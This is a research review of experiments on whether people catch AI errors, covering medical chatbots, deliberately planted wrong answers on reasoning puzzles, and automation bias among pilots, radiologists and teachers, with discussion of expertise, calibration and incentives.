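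This is some of the most direct evidence in Anthropic's research that domain expertise matters for checking. It comes from people who already knew AI well, and their familiarity with Claude evidently did not make up for not knowing the subject. But it is based on what people believe holds them back, and Anthropic did not test whether those with more expertise caught more errors. Volunteers on an AI course may also have more time and motivation to check than most users. Controlled tests of AI courses are a better guide to whether training helps.

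The participants also gave 18 substantial accounts of errors they had missed at first. About half of the people who gave these accounts had since changed how they work, for instance by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, or by approving each stage of a long task instead of only the final result. The interviews cannot show how many errors these users never discovered, because people can only describe the ones they found.

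## Members of the public: medical questions and planted wrong answers

Researchers who know the right answers in advance can count the errors that users miss. One team did this by asking members of the public to work through medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. Another team secretly instructed a chatbot to be wrong about half the time, then had people use it to solve short reasoning problems.

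### Ten medical scenarios

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults, aiming for a sample that resembled the national population. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. The three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering.

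Three randomly assigned groups each used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
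| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the others did.

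The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when working alone, but mentioned one in only 69% of their conversations with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The models working alone received a complete description written by doctors and a direct request for relevant conditions. Participants had to decide what to type, and may have chosen a course of action without listing every condition the chatbot had raised. But patients also have to decide what to type, so the lower figures better indicate how much a chatbot would help them.

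### Three ways for a conversation to fail

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Only seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes this as users not knowing what information to provide, which is a problem of domain expertise. The tenant in the earlier example had the same difficulty with the fixed term of the lease.

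The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong suggestions after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on an unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain. A user doesn't need medical knowledge to spot that error, but usually does to spot a wrong diagnosis.

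It can be hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot is responsible for a failure. Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second answer was right, because the scenario describes bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the two participants mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a warning sign that a doctor would ask about. People without medical training may not realise that this detail matters, so they would be safer if the chatbot asked about it.

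The third kind of failure was in choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on it. Someone who copied suggestions at random would have got about 34% right, which suggests that participants were barely better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The comparison is approximate because some participants will have added conditions of their own.

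A few participants did oversee the chatbot well. One, who had the symptoms of a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it to the right conclusion. Another seems to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. But two participants appeared to judge the advice by the chatbot's manner, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common these behaviors are.

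### Newer models and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will too. Better models may reduce some of the three kinds of failure more than others. A model that asks better questions can make up for a user's incomplete description, and a more accurate one makes fewer mistakes. But as long as a chatbot offers several possibilities, the user has to choose among them.

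Testing real people is expensive, but researchers can't easily replace it with simulations or exam questions. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and how well they did on a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. Exam scores were also a poor guide to users' performance, since some models scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which fewer than 20% of their human users gave the right answer.

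The study measured how people and chatbots performed together, so it can't provide a detection rate. Its participants also had no symptoms and nothing at stake, which probably made them less motivated to check. Even so, the chatbots helped far less than the assistant in Argentina, which already had the facts and usually gave one good answer. In this study, users had to supply the facts and choose from a list of answers of mixed quality, so their judgement probably mattered more.

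### Wrong answers planted on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled when the chatbot was wrong to measure how often people follow bad advice. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. A question of this type might ask how much a pen costs if a notebook and the pen cost £11 together and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. The answer is 50p, but many people think of £1.

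In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could use a chatbot on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People used it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the planted answer anyway. Those without a chatbot were right only 45.8% of the time. Comparing accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. People with access to the chatbot were right on 71.0% of the questions when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

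These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people gave up a correct answer, which is the stricter kind of over-reliance. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions for which it was set to be wrong. If they were right 45.8% of the time when they didn't consult it, like the people working alone, they must have been right only about 19% of the time when they did. Without the chatbot, they would presumably have been right on about 46% of those questions too, so roughly six in ten answers that would have been correct ended up wrong. By the same reasoning, about 85% of the answers that would have been wrong ended up correct when the chatbot was right.

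This assumes that people who consulted the chatbot were as able as those who did not. If weaker reasoners consulted it more, fewer of them would have answered correctly without it. Shaw and Nave's second experiment offers some support for the assumption, because frequent users of the chatbot scored almost the same on a reasoning test as people who used it once or never.

Participants followed right answers far more readily here than in the medical study, probably because this chatbot received the full question and gave a single answer, while the medical chatbots often gave several suggestions based on a partial description. People may therefore accept a chatbot's answer too readily when it gives only one definite answer, yet fail to benefit from good advice when it is mixed with bad.

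Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from deliberately handing a chatbot part of a task. Across their experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. But someone who thought hard and made the usual mistake would also be counted as surrendering, because we can't tell from a final answer how the person reached it. The 73.2% figure is therefore good evidence of how often people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, but weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

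The model's age matters less here than in the medical study, since the errors came from Shaw and Nave's instructions, not from GPT-4o's limits. A stronger model's real errors may be harder to spot than these, which anyone can check by adding two prices.

### Intelligence, curiosity and trust

Shaw and Nave measured three traits that might explain who resists a wrong answer. They tested fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, with 13 questions in two minutes. They used questionnaires to measure trust in AI and "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thought.

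In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the average person's odds of following a wrong answer. One standard deviation more trust multiplied the odds by about 3.5. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, did not clearly affect whether people followed a wrong answer once they had asked for it. But people with more of it consulted the chatbot less and were right more often when it was set to give wrong answers.

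Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from 1,372 people. They compared cases in which people followed a wrong answer with cases in which they rejected it and found the right one:

| One SD more of this trait | Odds of following the wrong answer multiplied by | Share following it, if the share was 79% before |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 | about 58% |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 | about 63% |
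| Trust in AI | 4.36 | about 94% |

The 79% starting share is the average across these cases. The last column is an approximate conversion. The differences between real groups would probably be smaller, because people with the same score also differ in other ways.

Intelligence seems to help people reject bad advice without making them reject advice in general. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, intelligence did not predict how often people followed the chatbot across right and wrong answers combined. We would expect this if more intelligent people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

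But more intelligent people may not be better at checking the chatbot's answers. They are more likely to know the right answer before they consult it, and this alone would produce a difference. Suppose one person would be right 65% of the time alone and another 30%, and both give up 59% of their correct answers when the chatbot is wrong. The first would end up right 27% of the time and the second 12%, although both respond to the chatbot in the same way. To separate prior knowledge from skill at checking, researchers would have to record each person's answer before showing them the chatbot's.

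The effect of trust is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust after finishing the problems. Trusting people may follow the chatbot more, but people who had just relied on it may also have reported more trust to be consistent with their choices. Telling people a chatbot's actual error rate, and then measuring which of its answers they follow, would provide better evidence.

### Time pressure, bonuses and feedback

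In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. A rejection in the table means that someone consulted the chatbot and gave a different answer. The last column shows sensitivity, calculated with the formula introduced earlier, where zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

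| Experiment and group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, chatbot available | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

Under time pressure, people rejected slightly more wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones, so they were no better at telling the two apart. Some may have run out of time before entering the chatbot's answer. With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones, so they did become better at telling them apart.

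This supports the economic model of checking, in which people check more when they gain more from being right. Many participants evidently had the ability to catch these errors but had not been using it. Even so, people with the bonus and feedback followed the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time. They were right on 45.5% of the questions when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered without it.

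Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so we cannot tell which one worked. Besides motivating participants, the feedback let them work out after a few questions that the chatbot was unreliable, which gave them a good reason to check its remaining answers. Ordinary users get no such feedback, and their chatbots are wrong less often, so the effect might be smaller for them.

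### What people believe about their own ability

Users who knew when they were likely to be wrong could check their answers in those cases. In the first experiment, however, confidence rose more than accuracy when people had a chatbot. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, while their accuracy averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, compared with 46%. In the third experiment, people were equally confident whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers.

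Confidence was somewhat informative in the third experiment, where each extra ten points of confidence in an answer went with 22% higher odds that it was right. AI does not always inflate confidence. In the medical study, people using GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident as those without a chatbot, and people using Command R+ were less confident. A mixed list of possible illnesses may be less reassuring than a single number with an explanation.

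Knowing about AI may not correct this. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people worked on logic problems from the American law-school admission test. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Welsch, one of the researchers, says AI literacy may be too technical to help people interact well with AI. For example, someone who can explain how a language model predicts words may be no quicker to notice a faulty argument.

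Self-ratings of AI skill do not consistently predict what people do. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their AI skills and of how well they monitor their own thinking predicted neither how they managed a chatbot during a science task nor their results. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people who said they were more familiar with AI terms were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The difference may come from the questions, since it is easier to say whether you know a term than to judge how critically you think. This is only a guess, because the groups and tasks also differed.

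Given these results, surveys of the general population are a poor way to compare how well more and less educated people can oversee AI. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 95.4% of users gave much the same answer, so education could hardly have made a difference. If half of the users were graduates, the gap between graduates and non-graduates could be at most about nine points, and only if every doubtful user were in the same group. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected between a fifth and two fifths of the wrong answers they saw, which leaves room for much larger differences.

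A finer scale would make a gap in confidence easier to see but not easier to explain. Graduates might rate themselves higher because they catch more errors, because they use chatbots more often, or because school taught them to think they are good at such tasks. They might also rate themselves lower because they know more about what can go wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires a test with known errors.

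### The missing comparison by schooling

The two largest experiments described here do not settle whether schooling helps. Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, medical expertise and experience with chatbots, but reported the main results for participants as a whole. Their tests of whether these characteristics affected the comparison between groups are in the supplement. Shaw and Nave's analysis covers intelligence, trust and thinking style, but not schooling.

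Differences in fluid intelligence could produce a gap between graduates and non-graduates that researchers might mistake for an effect of education. Suppose that people without a degree follow 80% of the wrong answers they see, and that graduates score half a standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. If intelligence has the effect that Shaw and Nave estimated, graduates would follow about 71%, even if nothing they learned at university made them better at checking. Controlling for intelligence would remove this nine-point gap, but might also hide a real benefit if schooling improves reasoning.

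A gap of this size isn't difficult to measure. If each person saw one planted error, about 290 people per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%. Researchers would also need to include correct answers and record people's own answers before showing them the chatbot's.

The type of question would matter as well. Shaw and Nave's problems favour general reasoning, since anyone willing to think for a minute can check the price of a pen. But someone who doesn't know the symptoms of gallstones can't spot a wrong claim about them by reasoning alone, and would have to look them up. Schooling might help with the first kind of error but do little for the second, where domain expertise is more likely to matter. Researchers have tested how well doctors and teachers are protected by their expertise.

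<!-- Note for the editor: the Fernandes et al. preprint (S3) is not used, because the refusal of the journal page also said not to look for the article elsewhere. The study appears only as Aalto University's own page describes it. -->

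## Doctors and teachers whose AI is sometimes wrong

We might expect doctors and teachers who use AI in their own field to catch errors that other people miss, because they know the subject. Psychologists tested a similar expectation about pilots long before chatbots existed.

### Errors in the cockpit

*Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA in the 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

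Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others.

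Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors, and doubting a tool's accuracy is evidently not enough to make people check it. The students who used the aid underestimated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. If they thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong, they had good reason to glance at the gauges, but most of them often didn't look, or looked and followed the aid anyway.

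Steering may have taken up the attention they needed. In their review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Professional pilots made both kinds of error in simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" seeing expected indications that had not been there. Experts' accounts of how they checked a machine are therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

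### Mammograms with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test of 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. The last two columns are calculated from the results, assuming that the radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions stays the same when wrong suggestions become rarer.

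| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Overall if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but less than half the time. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the overall accuracy gap between the least and most experienced groups would be under four points.

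Experience mattered especially when the supposed AI suggested too high a category, which can lead to unnecessary tests. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions significantly more often than either of the other groups.

The radiologists in the experiment read every mammogram with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of their mistakes they would have made without one. Only five of them were very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice and cannot be applied directly to practice. One advantage of the simulation is that the findings don't depend on how good AI was in 2023. But they may well depend on the ten correct suggestions at the start, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and on the high error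 rate that followed.

A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, adds the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false. The figures show how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable:

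| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups read these scans about equally well without the AI, so initial accuracy alone does not explain why the very experienced readers resisted it. They seem to have been better at sticking to a correct view, which the mammogram experiment could not show. But there were only nine readers, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the pattern considerably.

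The evidence is less clear when many studies are combined. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, found no statistically significant difference in AI-assisted accuracy between junior and senior doctors until it accounted for the type of scan. Junior doctors then did clearly worse, but perhaps only because they are worse at reading scans without AI.

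### Who gains from AI on chest X-rays?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for the characteristics of radiologists who benefit from AI. The 140 radiologists in their data read chest X-rays with and without AI, from a pool of 324 patients. For each of 15 findings, such as a fractured rib or an enlarged heart, the AI gave a probability but no explanation. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and Yu and colleagues measured their error as the distance from an expert reference on a scale of 0 to 100.

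AI reduced some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by as much as 1.3. Yu and colleagues could not predict these differences from years of experience, specialism in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools, alone or together. When they used all three to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, the two groups' errors fell by 0.07 and 0.09 points respectively, a negligible difference.

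Unaided skill did not reliably predict gains either, although luck in measurement can make it appear to. Suppose every radiologist has a true average error of 10 points, with or without AI, and luck moves each measurement up or down by 2. A radiologist who was unlucky without AI has a measured error of 12 and would average 10 with it, an apparent gain of 2. A lucky colleague would go from 8 to an average of 10, an apparent loss of 2. The AI seems to have helped the weaker reader and hurt the stronger one, although it had no effect on either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between lower unaided skill and larger gains when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each. Some earlier reports that AI helps weaker performers most may contain the same mistake.

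Whether the AI helped or hurt radiologists' accuracy depended on the size of its own error. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by nearly 17 points. Mistakes that large barely affected the overall average because they were rare (371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in which the AI was within 20 points).

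The direction of the AI's error mattered too. When the AI overstated the probability of a finding by 20 to 40 points, radiologists' error rose by about 3 points. When it understated the probability by the same amount, their error fell by slightly more than 2.5 points. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these patterns, because the AI's errors, the radiologists' own views and the difficulty of the case are all related. Still, false alarms were also what misled the less experienced readers of mammograms and brain scans.

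Experience may still help radiologists catch the AI's errors. Each radiologist's gain from AI is an average over right and wrong predictions. If experienced radiologists reject more wrong predictions but learn less from right ones, the two effects can cancel out, leaving their average gain similar to everyone else's. Radiologists who were more accurate alone remained more accurate with AI, so patients still benefited from their skill.

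### Knowing how often you are right

Calibration might explain some of what experience could not. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) chose a task that needs no professional training so that they could test many people. They showed 732 Americans 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

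Caplin and colleagues count an answer as correct if the stated probability is on the right side of 50%. Confidence is the probability given to the chosen side, so someone who puts the chance of being over 21 at 20% is 80% confident that the person is under 21. They then define

calibration = −|average confidence − share of answers correct|

The best possible score is zero. Someone who is 75% confident on average scores −0.10 whether they are right 65% or 85% of the time.

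People who were less accurate alone gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more. Those who were weak at the task and knew it benefited most. But weaker participants tended to be worse calibrated, which kept many of them from benefiting as much as they could have. Caplin and colleagues calculate that AI would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers nearly twice as much if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They projected this from a statistical model and did not train anyone to be better calibrated.

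Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, applied the same measures to all 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. According to Caplin and colleagues, the AI was better than about three quarters of the radiologists in the original experiment, so many of them could have gained much more by following it more closely.

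The table shows how a difference of one SD in each trait relates to the gain from AI, in percentage points.

| Traits in the analysis | One SD higher accuracy alone | One SD better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.009 |
| Both together | −0.685 | +0.493 |

Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who are better calibrated gain more. Calibration has no relationship with gains when accuracy is ignored, because well-calibrated radiologists also tend to be accurate and so have less room to improve, which offsets the benefit of calibration. The estimates change when Martin combines the two traits, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between them.

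Taken together, the estimates imply roughly the following gains for radiologists one SD above or below average on each trait:

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | +0.7 points | +1.7 points |
| More accurate | −0.7 points | +0.3 points |

Less accurate radiologists who know they are less accurate gain the most from AI, as in the experiment with photographs. Such radiologists are uncommon, however, given the correlation of 0.7. The table also suggests that accurate but poorly calibrated radiologists may do slightly worse with AI, perhaps because they are too confident to use its good advice or not confident enough to reject its bad advice.

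The calibration result is suggestive but fragile. It was not statistically significant when Martin used a finer measure that compares stated probabilities with outcomes across ten ranges, or when he limited the analysis to the 140 radiologists in a list supplied with Yu and colleagues' code. It was strongest in the part of the experiment where radiologists saw the AI's predictions only on a second look at the same X-rays, so some of the improvement there may come from looking twice. Martin also did not register the analysis in advance.

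Calibration may also partly reflect modesty. If most radiologists are overconfident, the better calibrated of two equally accurate radiologists is the less confident one, who may be more willing to take advice of any quality. When Martin replaced calibration with a measure of overconfidence, more confident radiologists seemed to gain less, but that result was not significant either.

Even perfect calibration of this kind would do little to help people find errors. A radiologist who is 90% confident in every reading and right 90% of the time has a perfect score, but that constant 90% doesn't show which readings are wrong. To decide when to check, a person needs to be less confident about the wrong answers than the right ones, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't measure that.

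### Blood clots, and five years of practice with the same AI

Experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens as professionals get used to an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of a system that looks for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. The study uses records of 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at an American hospital group, from before and after eight sites adopted the AI between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

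In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. They disagreed with 2 to 3% of its negative results throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give three possible explanations. Radiologists may have seen how flagged cases turned out and learned that the AI was usually right. They may have gradually stopped examining its findings critically. Or they may have worried about legal liability if they dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have a clot. The fall in rejections cannot distinguish between these, because it doesn't show which findings radiologists stopped rejecting. Suppose that 85 of every 100 positive findings are right:

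| | False findings rejected (of 15) | True findings rejected (of 85) | Total rejected | Findings judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 75 |
| Second year, if they learned | 11 | 1 | 12 | 95 |
| Second year, if they deferred | 4 | 8 | 12 | 81 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases. Radiologists who learned are now much better at telling true findings from false ones. Those who deferred simply reject fewer findings of every kind, and now accept 11 false ones instead of five. Their overall accuracy has also risen, though, because most of the findings they used to reject were true. A hospital could therefore see better results while its radiologists became worse at catching the AI's errors.

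The other records help only a little. Death rates among patients hardly changed, which is evidence against serious harm, but most patients had no clot and many other things affect survival. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also stayed at around 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer from this that radiologists weren't rushing, but most of those hours were presumably spent waiting, so radiologists could have read scans much faster without noticeably changing the total. Over the same period, the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. Radiologists with less time per scan would be more likely to defer to the AI, but we don't know how much other work they had.

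Some patients had a second scan within 30 days after the radiologist rejected the AI's positive finding on the first. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of these patients, and neither did in 65%. This is only weak evidence that almost a third of rejections were wrong, because the percentages cover only about 26 patients, doctors presumably ordered another scan because they were still worried, and a new clot could have formed in the meantime.

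Radiologists also continued to differ from one another. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive findings, while those at the sceptical end rejected about half. We would expect more agreement if they had all learned the AI's true accuracy. However, much of the spread could be chance. A typical radiologist read five or six of these scans a month and the AI flagged about one in ten, so an individual's yearly rate often rests on fewer than ten findings.

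As in the chest X-ray data, experience made no clear difference. Radiologists at least 21 years out of medical school agreed with 81% of positive findings, compared with 87% for those 6 to 10 years out. The differences between experience groups were not statistically significant, and agreement rates alone would not show who was right.

An independent panel could settle the matter by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from the first and second years, without knowing what the AI or the original radiologist had decided, and counting how many rejections were correct in each year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate how the AI affected radiologists' diagnostic skill.

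### Teachers and an unfair mark

In all these medical studies, part of the difficulty is reading the image. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed almost all such difficulty from a test of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, each labelled right or wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so 5 was too harsh and a fair mark was 8. For others, only one was right, so 5 was too lenient and a fair mark was 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

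| Mark already given | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for subject, region and the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues found that when the given mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient.

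The label mattered less than the mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers closed only a little over half of that gap when the mark was attributed to a colleague and just under half when it was attributed to the AI, though the information they needed was on the page. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth exactly two points, or thought that other things about a pupil should count. Several commented that a fair teacher considers illness or learning difficulties. Also, no group marked the exercise without first seeing a mark, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap was due to the 5.

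This experiment also provides some rare evidence on schooling among professionals. When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.44 points among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate. Among those with only a bachelor's degree, its effect was small and not statistically significant. Younger teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology also responded more to the label. Teaching experience made no significant difference.

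This result gives reason to doubt that more schooling automatically protects professionals against deference to AI, but it does not mean that postgraduate study makes teachers worse at checking AI. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences between groups because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The teachers with higher degrees may also have been younger or more at ease with technology. And the 0.44-point difference is between the two labels within the same group of teachers, so those with higher degrees could still have given fairer marks than their colleagues under both labels.

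It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks because they thought it competent. But when asked how able, fair and responsible the marker seemed, teachers rated the AI less able than a colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice. A simpler explanation could be that teachers expect machines to be strict and so find a harsh mark from one less surprising, but the experiment did not test this.

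### A standard to compare with, and the decision to look

To find an error, a person needs something to compare the output with. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers. Radiologists usually have no such standard, so they have to judge the image themselves. Expertise seems to help most here. Experienced readers of mammograms and brain scans resisted false suggestions better, presumably because they had a firmer idea of what a healthy breast or artery looks like. A patient with the same scan and AI report would have nothing to compare them with.

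But people don't always use a standard they have. The students and teachers had correct information in front of them when they let errors through, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their mistakes. Effort and incentives explain part of this, as the economic model of checking predicts. The students were also busy steering, and the teachers' only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, which depended on completing the survey and not on marking fairly.

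It is also hard to observe whether experts look at the AI's evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of the AI's positive findings, as did those who did it for about 45%. A group in between, at 26%, accepted 91%. The researchers suggest that the first group mostly ignored the AI, while the most active group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject some of its findings. If so, the same rejection rate can come from opposite habits. However, cursor movement is an imperfect measure, because a radiologist can study the full scan without moving the cursor over the AI's preview.

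Attitude to the job might matter more than knowledge here. In the flight simulations, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, so this does not show that an employer could get the same result by telling staff they are responsible.

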